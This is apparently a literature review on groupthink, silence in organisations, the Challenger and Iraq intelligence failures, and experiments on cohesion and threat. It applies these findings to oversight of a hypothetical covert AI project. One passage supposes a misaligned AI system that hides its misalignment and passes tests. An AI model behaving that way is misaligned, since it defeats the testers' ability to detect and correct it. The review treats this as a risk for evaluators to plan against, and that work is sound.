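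The evidence that individuals deny bad news is stronger than the evidence that denial spreads from one person to another. In one of the experiments Bénabou reviews, people learned how they ranked on intelligence or looks. They responded too little to bad news and came much closer to the right conclusion after good news. The bias disappeared when the ranking was random, which suggests that they were protecting a belief they cared about. In another study, managers in mortgage securitisation were more likely than property lawyers or financial analysts in other industries to buy a house at the peak of the American property bubble. They were risking their own money, so they probably believed what they were telling their clients. But neither study shows that one person's denial caused another's, and Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied such thinking across a whole firm or market.

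### Why a threatened leader may prefer a less able adviser

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) models why a leader who fears betrayal may avoid talented advisers. An able adviser is better at judging threats to the ruler, and therefore also better at judging when a plot would succeed.

Suppose that half of all plots would succeed, and that an adviser gains 10 by joining a successful plot and loses 20 by joining one that fails. An adviser who can't tell which plots will succeed would lose 5 on average by joining one, so he stays loyal, while an adviser who can tell joins the ones that will succeed. The ruler is safer with the less discerning adviser, although he gets worse advice. A ruler with few enemies can risk hiring the more discerning one.

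The political scientist Scott Gehlbach, who is building on this work with colleagues, credits Egorov and Sonin with the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. Sonin later called it a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013) and warned that such models are often no good for precise forecasts. The model shows that a leader's preference for mediocre advisers can be rational, but it doesn't show how often leaders act on that preference.

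The leader of a covert AI project might worry more about disclosure than about a coup. An engineer who understands exactly what is wrong with a system could explain it convincingly to a journalist or a regulator, so the leader might prefer one who understands less. But unlike a dictator, who can survive with dull ministers, the leader needs capable engineers to build advanced AI, so competitive pressure would limit how much technical ability the leader could give up. That pressure would do less to protect the jobs of people who only look for faults, since a system can seem to work well without them.

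### Three effects of loyalty screening

Loyalty screening could reduce a group's ability to notice danger, its willingness to report it, and the variety of its members' beliefs. These effects are easy to confuse because the leader hears fewer warnings in all three cases.

A leader who turns away capable people because he doubts their allegiance ends up with a less able group. This happens even if he doesn't fear talent, because he is choosing from fewer candidates. How much ability he loses depends on how scarce the skill is. If there are a thousand good accountants, he can insist on loyalty and still get an excellent one. If only a few dozen people know how to look for deception in an AI system, he may not find a loyal one.

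Members are less willing to speak up when they owe their positions to the leader's trust and could lose them by seeming disloyal. Prendergast's model describes this situation well, because someone who has worked closely with a leader for years usually knows what he thinks. But choosing members for loyalty can also make them more willing to speak. A leader who is certain of someone's allegiance may take her criticism as help, even if he would take the same words from a stranger as an attack. Someone devoted to a cause may also speak up to save it. Whether loyal members speak up less therefore depends on whether the leader treats disagreement as evidence of disloyalty.

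A group's beliefs become more alike when the leader selects people who already share his outlook. Even competent, completely frank members may then have no warning to give, because they all find the same reassuring explanation convincing. In Bénabou's model, members whose fates depend on the leader may also grow more alike in their beliefs after they join.

A simple example shows how much difference each effect could make. If five people each have an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing a fault, and report whatever they notice, the leader will hear about it 83 per cent of the time. If screening lowers each person's chance of noticing to 20 per cent, the figure falls to 67 per cent. If they notice as much as before but each report only half of what they notice, it falls to 56 per cent. If they notice and report as before, but think so much alike that either all see the fault or none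 does, it falls to 30 per cent.

These numbers are invented, and real people are never quite so alike, but the example shows why a leader might overlook the loss of variety. If he assessed his staff one at a time, he would find each as competent and honest as ever. Promising protection wouldn't help either, because it would only encourage them to report what they had noticed.

### How often employees keep quiet

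Researchers have found that employees in ordinary workplaces often keep quiet. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that silence can become a shared habit when employees believe that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. They traced this partly to managers who dislike negative feedback and assume that they know best. Their article proposed a theory but did not test it on a sample.

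Three years later, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). About 85 per cent recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common reason was fear that others would view them negatively, which could damage relationships they valued.

James Detert and Amy Edmondson interviewed nearly 200 people at all levels of a large high-technology company. *Why Employees Are Afraid to Speak* (2007) reports that about half felt it was unsafe to speak up or challenge established ways of doing things, even though the company had an ombudsman and grievance procedures. People held back suggestions for improvement as well as complaints, apparently because the personal risk seemed immediate while the benefit to the company was uncertain.

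In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), Detert and Edmondson described five rules that employees take for granted. Employees believe that:

- a boss will take criticism of a project he is attached to as criticism of himself;
- they need solid data or a solution before they speak;
- they shouldn't go over the boss's head;
- they shouldn't embarrass the boss in public;
- speaking up will harm their careers.

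In the surveys that followed, people who held such beliefs more strongly also reported staying silent more. The rule about solid data matters most for early warnings, because the first sign of a serious fault is often a single result that nobody can explain. An engineer who waits until she has proof or a remedy may see waiting as professional good manners.

This research shows that silence is common in ordinary firms and that people often attribute it to risk. It doesn't show how often silence led to a serious error. The evidence is also self-reported, and saying you kept quiet out of prudence is more flattering than admitting you couldn't be bothered. The interviews also couldn't detect doubts that people had talked themselves out of long before, the kind that interested Janis most.

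### Where the two views disagree

If incentives are enough to cause silence, a leader who can end people's careers should hear few objections even from subordinates who dislike one another and have no team spirit. Janis wouldn't call this groupthink, since he thought closeness was necessary for it. He would expect the greatest danger in a friendly group whose members have little power over each other. On the incentive view, such a group should argue freely, because its members risk little by objecting.

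The incentive view has trouble explaining the smokers Janis observed, who pressed one another to agree although presumably none of them could punish anyone. A defender could reasonably reply that disapproval is also a penalty, and Milliken and her colleagues' interviews support this, because the people they spoke to feared for their relationships. But if every unpleasant feeling counts as a penalty, the incentive view can explain any silence and can't be distinguished from Janis's. It is therefore better limited to penalties that other people impose, such as a lost job, lost access or a snub. This excludes the inner discomfort at disunity that Janis describes, which would arise even if nobody else ever learned of the doubt.

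The incentive view explains Schlesinger more easily. He saved his objections for private memos to Kennedy, as one would expect if objecting in front of the others would have hurt him most.

The two views also lead to different predictions about protected reporting. If members are hiding doubts because they fear the consequences, a guarantee against punishment or a way to report anonymously should produce more warnings. These measures should produce few if members no longer have doubts because they are close to the group. Researchers could test this by introducing anonymous reporting in some groups and not in others, then counting how many of the additional reports were correct, since anonymity also makes it easier to pass on grudges and guesses.

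In Bénabou's account, by contrast, a group in denial may not want to hear from a dissenter and can easily ignore an anonymous note. But if members know from the start that they will keep hearing bad news, they gain less by explaining it away. He therefore argues that a group benefits from committing in advance to protect dissent, even though everyone may later want to silence the dissenter. The commitment does little if the leader can withdraw it.

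Anonymity is also hard to maintain in a very small group. If only two of five engineers had access to a test, the leader knows that a report about it probably came from one of them and can guess which. An engineer who expects this will treat the anonymous channel as if it required her name. She might feel safer reporting to someone the leader can't dismiss, but in a covert project that person would first have to be told about the project.

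## The sceptics' view: politics, routine and error explain the failures

The sceptics argue that the famous failures can be explained without the group process that Janis and the incentive theorists assume, in which closeness or fear keeps doubts from affecting decisions. Leaders may choose badly for political reasons, engineers may get used to a danger, and analysts may draw a reasonable conclusion that happens to be false. All of this can happen in groups that aren't close and where people speak freely.

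The fullest statement of the case is *Beyond Fiasco*, in which the management scholars Aldag and Fuller reviewed two decades of work on groupthink. They credited Janis with getting people to study how groups decide, but knew of no study that had tested his whole model or whose results all agreed with it. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies over that period, although the word had entered an American dictionary within three years of Janis's book.

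### Cases chosen for how they ended

Janis wrote in his early draft that he had spent two years studying the Bay of Pigs and other "major fiascos". Aldag and Fuller argue that studying only fiascos can't reveal what causes them, because the features they share may be just as common among successes.

If nine in ten presidential circles are close, and closeness has no effect on their decisions, a researcher who picks five failures will still find a close group in all five 59 per cent of the time. Something like this seems to have happened with Janis's cases. McCauley re-examined eight decisions from Janis's book and found high cohesion and an outside threat in every one, including the two that Janis admired, so neither factor could explain why some decisions were better than others.

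Aldag and Fuller thought Janis's vocabulary of "symptoms", "defects" and "victims" made hindsight bias worse. They proposed that researchers record how many alternatives a group considered instead of asking whether it considered too few.

Watergate shows that whether a decision is classed as a fiasco can depend on how it turned out. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) points out that Nixon's group came close to succeeding. If the cover-up had held, nobody would have listed it as a fiasco, even though the group's discussions would have been the same.

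Janis also studied two successes, the Marshall Plan and the missile crisis, but he knew how those had ended when he chose them, so they do little to answer the criticism that he picked failures. Defenders have a better reply in the study by Herek, Janis and Huth. Its 19 crises included good and bad outcomes, and poor procedure still went with poor results, though the study has other weaknesses. The criticism therefore seriously damages Janis's original argument but doesn't show that procedure is unimportant.

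### Overlapping causes and symptoms

Of the causes Janis proposed, a directive leader has the most consistent support. Aldag and Fuller were unimpressed by this evidence, because a group whose leader pushes his own view and shuts off discussion will, almost by definition, consider few alternatives.

Janis's symptoms and defects overlap in the same way. Explaining away warnings is a symptom and failing to re-examine the risks of the preferred option is a defect, but a historian could cite the same remark as evidence of both. Gregory Moorhead and John Montanari tried to measure symptoms and defects separately with questionnaires, but their results led them to doubt that the two were distinct.

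This objection is weaker against experiments, where researchers can train a leader in one style and then count the facts that members mention, so the result isn't true by definition. Aldag and Fuller also complained that researchers often confuse a leader who insists on a conclusion with one who insists on a procedure. A leader who makes everyone write down the risks before discussing a plan is directive too, but probably does the group good.

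### Must the symptoms occur together?

Janis thought certain conditions produce the symptoms, which in turn produce the defects. If so, the items within each group should tend to appear together. Moorhead and Montanari's questionnaires gave this little support, since the eight symptoms reduced to five clusters and the seven defects to three. McCauley's count of six conditions that varied across Janis's cases also gives the theory little support. In the six decisions he classed as groupthink, the conditions were present 21 times out of a possible 36, or 58 per cent. In the two good decisions, they were present 5 times out of 12, or 42 per cent. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but Watergate alone accounts for six of the 21.

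Esser defends groupthink as a syndrome, which an investigator can recognise from the overall pattern even if some elements are missing. He points out that a group without an enemy can't stereotype one, and that a group with no outside sources of information has less need for a mindguard. This is a fair reply, since doctors don't expect every patient to have every symptom. But doctors need some idea of how many symptoms are enough for a diagnosis, and investigators of groupthink have rarely decided this before looking at a case.

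Turner and Pratkanis distinguish three versions of the theory. In the strict version, groupthink occurs only when all of Janis's conditions are present. In the additive version, it grows stronger as more of them are present. In the liberal version, the effects depend on which conditions are present in each situation. They found no published study that supported the strict or additive versions, and thought the liberal one fitted the evidence better. But the liberal version predicts the least, because nobody has worked out beforehand which sets of conditions are dangerous.

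In its loosest usage, groupthink means anything a group did before a failure. Aldag (2022) points out in *Groupthink – a monument to truthiness?* that this is essentially a tautology, since it makes every bad decision an example of groupthink.

Aldag and Fuller's own replacement for Janis's theory, a general model of group problem-solving, lists dozens of factors, from time pressure to members' political motives, without assuming how they affect one another. It is hard to see what evidence could count against such a list, whereas Janis's theory can at least be proved wrong. A historian could use the list to avoid overlooking something, but it doesn't predict whether a covert AI project would make worse decisions than an open one.

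### Kennedy's political reasons

Aldag and Fuller thought it naive of Janis to write as if groups meet to find the best decision. Leaders also call meetings to get people to accept a choice, and members may go along as a deliberate political act, to protect their positions or show which side they are on.

In *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later*, Kramer (1998) tested the political explanation on two of Janis's main cases, using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that had become available since Janis wrote. He concluded that the wish to keep the group together mattered less than Janis had argued, and that Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the political consequences, especially the risk to their reputations.

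It is easy to believe that politics influenced Kennedy. He had attacked the Republicans during the 1960 campaign for letting Cuba go communist. If he cancelled the Bay of Pigs landing, the exiles would come back and tell everyone that he had abandoned a plan Eisenhower had urged on him. Dulles called this the "disposal problem".

Kennedy may therefore have seen cancellation as a certain loss and the invasion as a gamble. Glen Whyte, whose work Aldag and Fuller discuss, argued that many fiascos have this form. People often take risks to escape a certain loss, and discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leans. Suppose Kennedy would lose 50 units of reputation by cancelling, none if the landing succeeded and 100 if it failed. With the one-in-three chance of success that Bowles reported, he would lose 67 on average by going ahead. Cancelling would be the better choice,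 but a man who badly wanted to avoid a certain loss might still order the landing, even with complete information and candid advisers.

Kramer's findings count most heavily against Janis's explanation of why Kennedy and Johnson chose as they did. They also make Janis's remedies look less promising, because a more argumentative group may not change the mind of a president who has political reasons for his choice. Aldag and Fuller similarly argued that encouraging open debate at one meeting treats a symptom if everything else about the organisation discourages dissent.

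But politics doesn't explain why the group knew so little about its own plan. A politically calculating president had good reason to ask whether the exiles could still reach the mountains, since the capture of the whole brigade would embarrass him far more than a cancelled invasion. Kramer can be right about Kennedy's motives while Janis is right that the group failed to examine its fallback plan. The advisers may also have kept quiet because they understood the politics, in which case the incentive view would better explain their silence.

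The new evidence has limits too. Someone who attended a disastrous meeting may prefer to remember that the President had already decided, because this makes his own silence matter less. Documents from the time partly guard against this, but they rarely record a president's private calculations.

Turner and Pratkanis count Kramer among those who want to reformulate groupthink, on the grounds that a desire to keep political power might itself produce it. This reformulation keeps the term but abandons Janis's main claim that closeness causes groupthink, because the members would be trying to protect a president's power rather than their own unity.

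Another possibility is that Kennedy's group was not close enough. He had been in office for less than three months when the exiles landed. Carrie Leana, whom Aldag and Fuller cite, argued that members of a new group are unsure of their roles and hesitate to challenge one another, while people who have worked together before feel secure enough to argue. A chapter in *Beyond Groupthink* (1997), edited by 't Hart, Stern and Sundelius, calls this "newgroup syndrome" and applies it to the Bay of Pigs. The idea would help to explain why many of the same men argued better in 1962. It would also imply that a covert project whose members had worked together for years might be safer than one assembled in a hurry, roughly the opposite of what Janis would have expected.

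### Challenger: getting used to a danger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. Their company built the shuttle's booster rockets, whose joints relied on rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping. The forecast was much colder than for any previous launch, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. They recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 53°F (12°C).

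NASA managers on the conference call objected to the evidence, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to discuss it. During the break, one Thiokol manager told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation over the engineers' objections. A joint leaked the next day, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

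The engineers had noticed the danger to Challenger and reported it to people who could have stopped the launch, but those people didn't believe them. Urging the engineers to speak up would have been pointless. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that their warning also never reached the senior NASA officials who gave final approval.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to the usual account that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. She explained the launch by what she called the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of anomalies as normal because earlier ones did no harm.

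In 1981, hot gas damaged an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight. The designers had not expected any damage, but engineers studied the problem, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and classed the risk as acceptable. Later flights also came back with damage, and each safe return made the next case look less alarming. By 1986, without anyone having to hide anything, NASA was judging new damage against what it had already accepted rather than against the original design. Vaughan thought that pressure to keep flying contributed, as did the division of work among many offices, which made the whole pattern hard to see.

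Seven earlier flights had returned safely with heat damage to the seals in these joints. Their return was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because seven successes can't do much to distinguish a small risk from an intolerable one. If such damage carried a 1 per cent chance of disaster on each flight, all seven would return safely 93 per cent of the time. If the chance were 10 per cent, they would still all return 48 per cent of the time.

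The engineers' case also suffered from poor analysis. The discussion that night compared only the flights with O-ring damage, and because one of those was in warm weather, temperature seemed to be a poor predictor of damage. The commission later included the undamaged flights. All four launches with O-rings at 63°F (17°C) or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones about once in 300 times. That comparison might have persuaded the managers, and it needed only data that Thiokol and NASA already had.

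Several researchers have nevertheless read the launch as groupthink. Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer coded 88 statements in the commission's report and found twice as many for groupthink as against it. The proportion for groupthink rose during the last day before the launch. Aldag and Fuller replied that agreement normally grows as a group approaches a decision, and that the report contained no statements about whether the group was cohesive. Esser and Lindoerfer acknowledged that they had no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether a successful launch would have scored differently.

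Others have applied Janis's checklist to the same accident with different results. Esser reports that Moorhead and two colleagues found all eight symptoms, whereas his own later study found five. Both studies diagnosed groupthink, but they disagreed about whether NASA had failed to consider the risks. Rose lists a third study, by Maier, which rejected the diagnosis because two of the conditions did not fit. The checklist is a poor instrument if experts who apply it to much the same evidence differ this much.

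The groupthink reading is most convincing for the break in the conference call. One manager pressed a doubting colleague to change his mind, the four managers left the other engineers out of the final decision, and NASA's middle managers then kept the dispute from their superiors. But Thiokol also had a strong commercial reason to please NASA, so the incentive view explains the same behaviour at least as well. Neither view explains why the shuttle had been flying with damaged seals for years. Vaughan's account does, and it also explains why the managers heard a warning about O-rings as a familiar problem rather than an emergency.

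But one of the objections to Janis also applies to her account. She studied a single case, which she chose because it had ended in disaster. Engineers accept small anomalies in most complicated machines, usually without anyone getting hurt, and those cases rarely get studied. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators found that NASA had come to regard foam striking the shuttle as routine in much the same way. This second example helps, but it is another disaster at the same agency. It is reasonable to believe that normalisation happens, but these cases don't show how often it leads to harm.

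Vaughan's account doesn't require members to be loyal or close. Staff at an AI company that works openly could get used to their systems' odd behaviour just as staff on a covert project could, if the behaviour did no harm for long enough. But the covert project would have fewer newcomers and outside reviewers, who are the people most likely to find the behaviour strange.

### The Iraq weapons estimate

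In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded the following March, and inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. In its 2004 report, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence blamed the error partly on "group think". It found that analysts had presumed that Iraq had the weapons, treated ambiguous evidence as proof and played down contrary evidence. The agencies had procedures for challenging such assumptions, including devil's advocates, but had not used them.

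The political scientist Robert Jervis rejected the diagnosis of groupthink in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006). Janis wrote about small groups whose members meet regularly and value their unity, but the estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes came from a large community of separate agencies, and many of their analysts had little contact with one another. Some agencies also disagreed in writing, so it is hard to say that the community was under an illusion of unanimity. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and the Energy Department's experts doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were meant for enriching uranium.

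Jervis also thought the conclusion was plausible, though wrong. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and concealed parts of its programmes after the Gulf War of 1991. It then obstructed inspectors while sanctions did it enormous damage. Analysts couldn't see why a government would endure the sanctions if it had nothing to hide. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an interrogator that he had not wanted to look weak to Iran, but few people had taken this explanation seriously before the war. Jervis believed that better analysis would have made the agencies much less certain, but probably would not have led them to the opposite conclusion.

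An example with invented numbers shows how both could be true. Suppose an analyst is 85 per cent sure that Iraq has weapons. Inspectors then search several suspected sites and find nothing, a result three times as likely if Iraq has no weapons as if it does. The analyst's confidence should fall to about 65 per cent. She still wrongly thinks Iraq probably has weapons, but a government deciding whether to go to war might act differently on 65 per cent than on near certainty.

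Defenders can point out that the Senate committee named several of Janis's symptoms, including pressure to conform and collective rationalisation. But several are not enough by Janis's own standard, and the committee did not show that closeness had caused them. Defenders can also look for groupthink in President George W. Bush's own circle, as the textbook chapter *Groupthink and Presidential Decision Making* does. That circle was small enough to fit Janis's theory, but it did not write the estimate, so groupthink there might help explain the decision to invade but not the analysts' mistake.

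Jervis argues persuasively that the estimate was not groupthink in Janis's sense, but he agreed with the committee that the analysts' methods were poor. They rarely asked what they would expect to see if Iraq had no weapons, and they relied too heavily on weak sources. Much of the case for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA did not question directly until after the invasion. These were serious faults whether the analysts were close friends, afraid for their careers or used to assuming Iraq had hidden weapons.

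A small secret group could correct the first of these faults without admitting outsiders. For example, before testing an AI system, members could write down the results they would expect if the system were misaligned and able to hide it. If they would expect such a system to pass, a pass should do little to reassure them.

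## Does cohesion cause bad decisions? Experiments and archival tests

Janis thought groupthink required a close group, while the sceptics doubt that closeness does any harm. His historical cases can't settle this, because nearly all the groups in them were close. In an experiment, researchers can make some groups closer than others, give them all the same problem and compare the results. Esser reviewed 11 laboratory studies of groupthink from the theory's first 25 years, most of them with students.

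### Friends, strangers and directive leaders

Flowers ran the first of these experiments in 1977, and Rajakumar (2019) describes it in *Why Empirical Studies of the Groupthink Model have Failed*. Forty groups, each with three students and a trained leader, played the administrators of a troubled school. They had 30 minutes to agree on a solution, and each member had some facts that the others lacked. Some leaders recruited their own acquaintances, while others led strangers. Flowers told some leaders to state their preference first and stress agreement, and told the rest to ask for every view and withhold their own preference until everyone had spoken.

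In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) reported that groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the facts. Groups of friends did no better or worse than groups of strangers. Members felt equally free to speak under both kinds of leader, so a directive leader may narrow a discussion without the members noticing, and asking them whether they felt free to speak would not reveal the problem.

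Flowers compared about 20 groups of friends with about 20 groups of strangers, which was enough to reliably detect only a large difference, so friendship might still do some harm. But the leader's style made a clear difference in the same 40 groups, which suggests that it matters more than friendship.

In 1985 Carrie Leana repeated the experiment with 208 students and a more realistic kind of closeness. Her close groups were classmates who had worked together for 15 weeks, and her other groups were strangers. Each group had 20 minutes to decide which employees a struggling company should lay off. Groups with directive leaders again proposed and discussed fewer solutions. Contrary to Janis's prediction, the classmates shared more of their information than the strangers did. Leana thought they might have felt comfortable enough to speak their minds. But they had also practiced solving problems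 together, so we can't tell from her experiment whether comfort or practice made the difference.

Leana also found that groups tended to accept a directive leader's solution even though their members privately agreed with it less. This seems to fit the incentive view's account of silence better than Janis's account, in which members persuade themselves. But these leaders had no power over anyone's career, so members may just have wanted to be polite or to finish on time.

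Two other experiments chose people by personality. In 1982 Fodor and Smith found that groups mentioned fewer facts and considered fewer options when their leader had a strong need for power. They also tried to create cohesion by offering a reward to the best group, but this had no effect. *Testing the groupthink model* (Richardson Ahlfinger and Esser, 2001) compared leaders who promoted their own solutions with leaders who did not, and formed some groups from people with a strong tendency to conform. According to Esser's summary, groups whose leaders promoted their own solutions showed more self-censorship and mindguarding and mentioned fewer facts, but members' tendency to conform had no effect. This last result is only mildly reassuring about loyalty screening. A general tendency to conform is a poor measure of loyalty, because someone devoted to one leader may be stubborn with everybody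 else.

The evidence that directive leaders narrow discussion is fairly consistent, but there is much less evidence that they make decisions worse. Flowers did not score the quality of the decisions, and when Turner and Pratkanis reviewed the experiments on leadership in 1998, they found no harm to performance. A group can overlook several facts and still choose well if those facts wouldn't have changed the answer.

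### Telling groups that they are compatible

Other researchers created closeness by giving members false information. In 1984 Callaway and Esser gave students a personality questionnaire, then told some groups that their members were well matched and others that no good match had been possible. They also gave some groups written advice on making decisions, such as considering every option. In one task, the groups imagined a fire at sea and ranked the salvaged items by their value for survival. The researchers compared each ranking with one by experts.

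In the first analysis, neither closeness nor the advice made any difference. The researchers then regrouped the results by how close members said their groups had been, and found that moderately close groups made the best decisions. Very close groups without the advice made the worst decisions and disagreed least.

The second result is what Janis would have predicted, but it is weak evidence. Members rated their closeness after the discussion, so quick agreement might have made a group feel close. The researchers also tried this analysis only after they had found nothing with the planned one, and people who keep looking for patterns sometimes find one by chance.

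Courtright's 1978 experiment produced part of the same pattern. Close groups disagreed least when he told them that time was short and that they should concentrate on agreeing. Their solutions were no worse than those of other groups, but with 24 groups spread over six conditions, he could easily have missed a difference.

In a later experiment, Callaway, Marriott and Esser told all 28 groups that their members were compatible, but filled some groups with people who liked to argue and take charge. These groups disagreed more, felt less anxious and made better decisions. The result offers some support for Janis's idea that people agree to relieve anxiety, since people who don't find argument stressful have less need to avoid it.

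### Closeness under threat

Turner and her colleagues thought earlier experiments had found so little because the participants, such as students playing administrators in a crisis, had nothing at stake. So they threatened some of their own groups with embarrassment.

The researchers gave 60 groups of three students a problem about an assembly line where work kept piling up at the station of Joe, an ageing worker. The obvious solution, moving Joe elsewhere, scored 3 out of 7. Hiring more workers, which the case materials ruled out, scored 1, and rotating everyone each hour scored 7. Members of the close groups wore tags with a group name and spent five minutes listing what they had in common, while members of the other groups listed their differences. In the high-threat groups, a video camera stood in the room, and the researchers said they would show recordings of badly functioning groups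 in training classes on campus and at companies.

The groups' average scores were:

| | Low threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|
| Less close groups | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| Closer groups | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Closeness raised the average score by about 1.1 points when threat was low and lowered it by about 1.5 when it was high. Averaged across both threat levels, the closer groups scored 2.90 and the others 3.10, which is almost no difference. Earlier experiments might have found no effect because closeness helps in some conditions and harms in others.

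But the least close, least threatened groups did as badly as the close, threatened ones. Janis's theory doesn't explain this, though he suggested elsewhere that groups without any attachment might bargain for advantage instead of solving the problem. The close, threatened groups also didn't show the most symptoms of groupthink, and members of close groups said they were more comfortable raising objections.

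The close, threatened groups seem to have thought of better ideas than the ones they chose. The options they reported rejecting scored 2.93 on average, against 2.39 for their final solutions. The researchers did not test this difference, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, these groups had more trouble choosing good solutions than thinking of them.

It is also unclear whether the experiment created closeness and threat at all. When Turner and colleagues asked participants afterwards, those with group names did not report feeling closer, and those facing the camera did not generally report feeling more threatened. The researchers tested the name tags again on 24 new groups with better questionnaires and did find a difference. On one scale from 3 to 21, members with group names averaged 17.6 and the others 15.2, a modest difference between groups that all got on fairly well.

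In a third experiment, the researchers gave every group the name tags and the list of similarities, and threatened some groups as before. Some of the threatened groups also worked with background music, which the researchers falsely described as very distracting. The threatened groups without music made the worst decisions. Those with music did better, presumably because they could blame the music if they failed.

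Turner and her colleagues concluded that members of a threatened group make worse decisions because they try to protect their good opinion of the group. Having an excuse reduces their need to do this. The explanation would apply to AI engineers who find a warning sign of misalignment in a system they built, because the sign reflects badly on their work. They might examine it more honestly if they believed any competent team could have produced the same fault.

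Turner and Pratkanis (2014), in *Preventing Groupthink Risk through Deliberative Discussion*, again found that threat made close groups decide badly. But close, threatened groups that were given strategies for discussing the problem made the best decisions of all. If this result holds up, a better procedure is enough, and a group doesn't need to become less close, which would be hard to arrange.

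These experiments all come from the same small circle of researchers, and other work suggests that threat can do harm whether or not a group is becoming closer. *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* followed 31 groups of male students through a simulated conflict over values and scarce resources. Groups solved problems less well when their sense of threat rose sharply, whether or not their cohesion also rose. In 1985 Gladstein and Reilly had 24 teams of business students run imaginary companies for six days. Teams handled information less fully when costly events such as natural disasters struck their companies. So it is reasonable to believe that threat can harm a group's decisions, but less certain that closeness makes the harm worse.

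### Liking one another and caring about the task

Cohesion can come from liking, pride in belonging or commitment to the task, and these need not affect decisions in the same way. In 1994 Mullen and three colleagues statistically combined the results of nine laboratory studies in a meta-analysis and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. Esser reports, however, that their data suggested cohesion may go with worse decisions when it comes from liking and the group is large. They did not see this pattern when cohesion came from pride or commitment to the task.

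This fits Janis's emphasis on amiability, but the evidence is fragile because dividing nine studies by type of cohesion and group size leaves very few in each category. The overall result also doesn't show that cohesion is harmless, because if cohesion helps unthreatened groups and harms threatened ones, as in the first experiment by Turner and her colleagues, averaging across studies could hide both effects.

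Bernthal and Insko tried to separate liking from commitment in a 1993 experiment with 138 female students. They used false test results to tell some groups that they had excellent social skills and others that they were excellent at solving problems. The groups that believed they were good at the task but poor socially scored lowest on what the researchers called social confidence, which included feelings such as invulnerability and moral superiority. This supports the distinction between liking and commitment, but the researchers measured how members felt about their groups, so the experiment doesn't show that the friendlier groups made worse decisions.

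Loyalty to a cause looks more like commitment than liking, but these experiments did not test the kind of commitment that a group chosen for loyalty may have. A student committed to a laboratory task wants to find a good answer, whereas a member of a secret project may be committed to an answer the leader has already chosen, such as the belief that the project must succeed before a rival does. That gives her a reason to resist bad news. The results therefore don't show that choosing members for loyalty makes a group safer.

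### Testing the whole theory at once

Most of these experiments tested only two of Janis's conditions. Park (2000), in *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables*, measured all 24 variables in the theory, from cohesion to the quality of the final decision. Park gave 64 groups of four students 50 minutes to work on a problem based on a real dispute at a nuclear energy company, and analysed videos of their discussions. Some members had information that others in their group lacked.

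Park confirmed only two of the 23 links that Janis's theory predicted between individual variables, and even those two may be due to luck. If none of the links were real and each had a 5 per cent chance of looking real, two or more would look real about a third of the time.

But 64 groups are too few to show that the other links don't exist. A correlation of 0.2 between one of Janis's causes and one of his symptoms would be weak but could still matter, and a simple test with 64 groups would detect it only about 35 per cent of the time. The groups were also made up of strangers brought together for the session, so hardly any can have been close in Janis's sense. Park's results are evidence against the theory as a precise chain of causes, but we can learn little from them about very close groups.

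In 1986 Moorhead and Montanari studied 45 student teams that had competed in a business simulation for three months. Insulation from outsiders was the condition most closely associated with poor performance. Members of more cohesive teams held back their opinions less and considered more alternatives, but they also discouraged dissent more.

The result about insulation is directly relevant to a covert AI project, but it comes from one study of students who rated their own teams. Insulated teams also said they consulted experts more often, which is hard to reconcile with being insulated. The researchers did not isolate any teams themselves, so weak teams might have kept to themselves because they were weak.

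### What the archives add

Historical records cover decisions with real stakes by people who knew one another. In 1979 the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared leaders' public statements in cases Janis had classed as groupthink with those in cases Janis admired. Speakers in the groupthink cases described the issues more simply and praised their own side more. Contrary to Janis's theory, they did not speak worse of their opponents. Public statements are an odd source for this, though, because a president selling a risky policy has good reason to make it sound simple, whatever he thinks in private.

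In 1992 Tetlock and colleagues studied ten decisions with a more demanding method, the Q-sort, in which a coder ranks a fixed set of statements by how well each describes a group. The researchers coded each decision from accounts in books, then compared the rankings with ideal patterns for groupthink and for careful decision-making. Their results matched Janis's classification of his seven cases. The researchers also classed Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany as groupthink, but not President Carter's failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980.

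They then fitted a statistical model of Janis's causal chain. Faults in the group's structure and procedure strongly predicted that members would seek agreement. Agreement-seeking predicted the symptoms, and the symptoms predicted poor decision-making. Cohesion and a stressful situation were only weakly linked to agreement-seeking, so the researchers suggested removing both from the theory.

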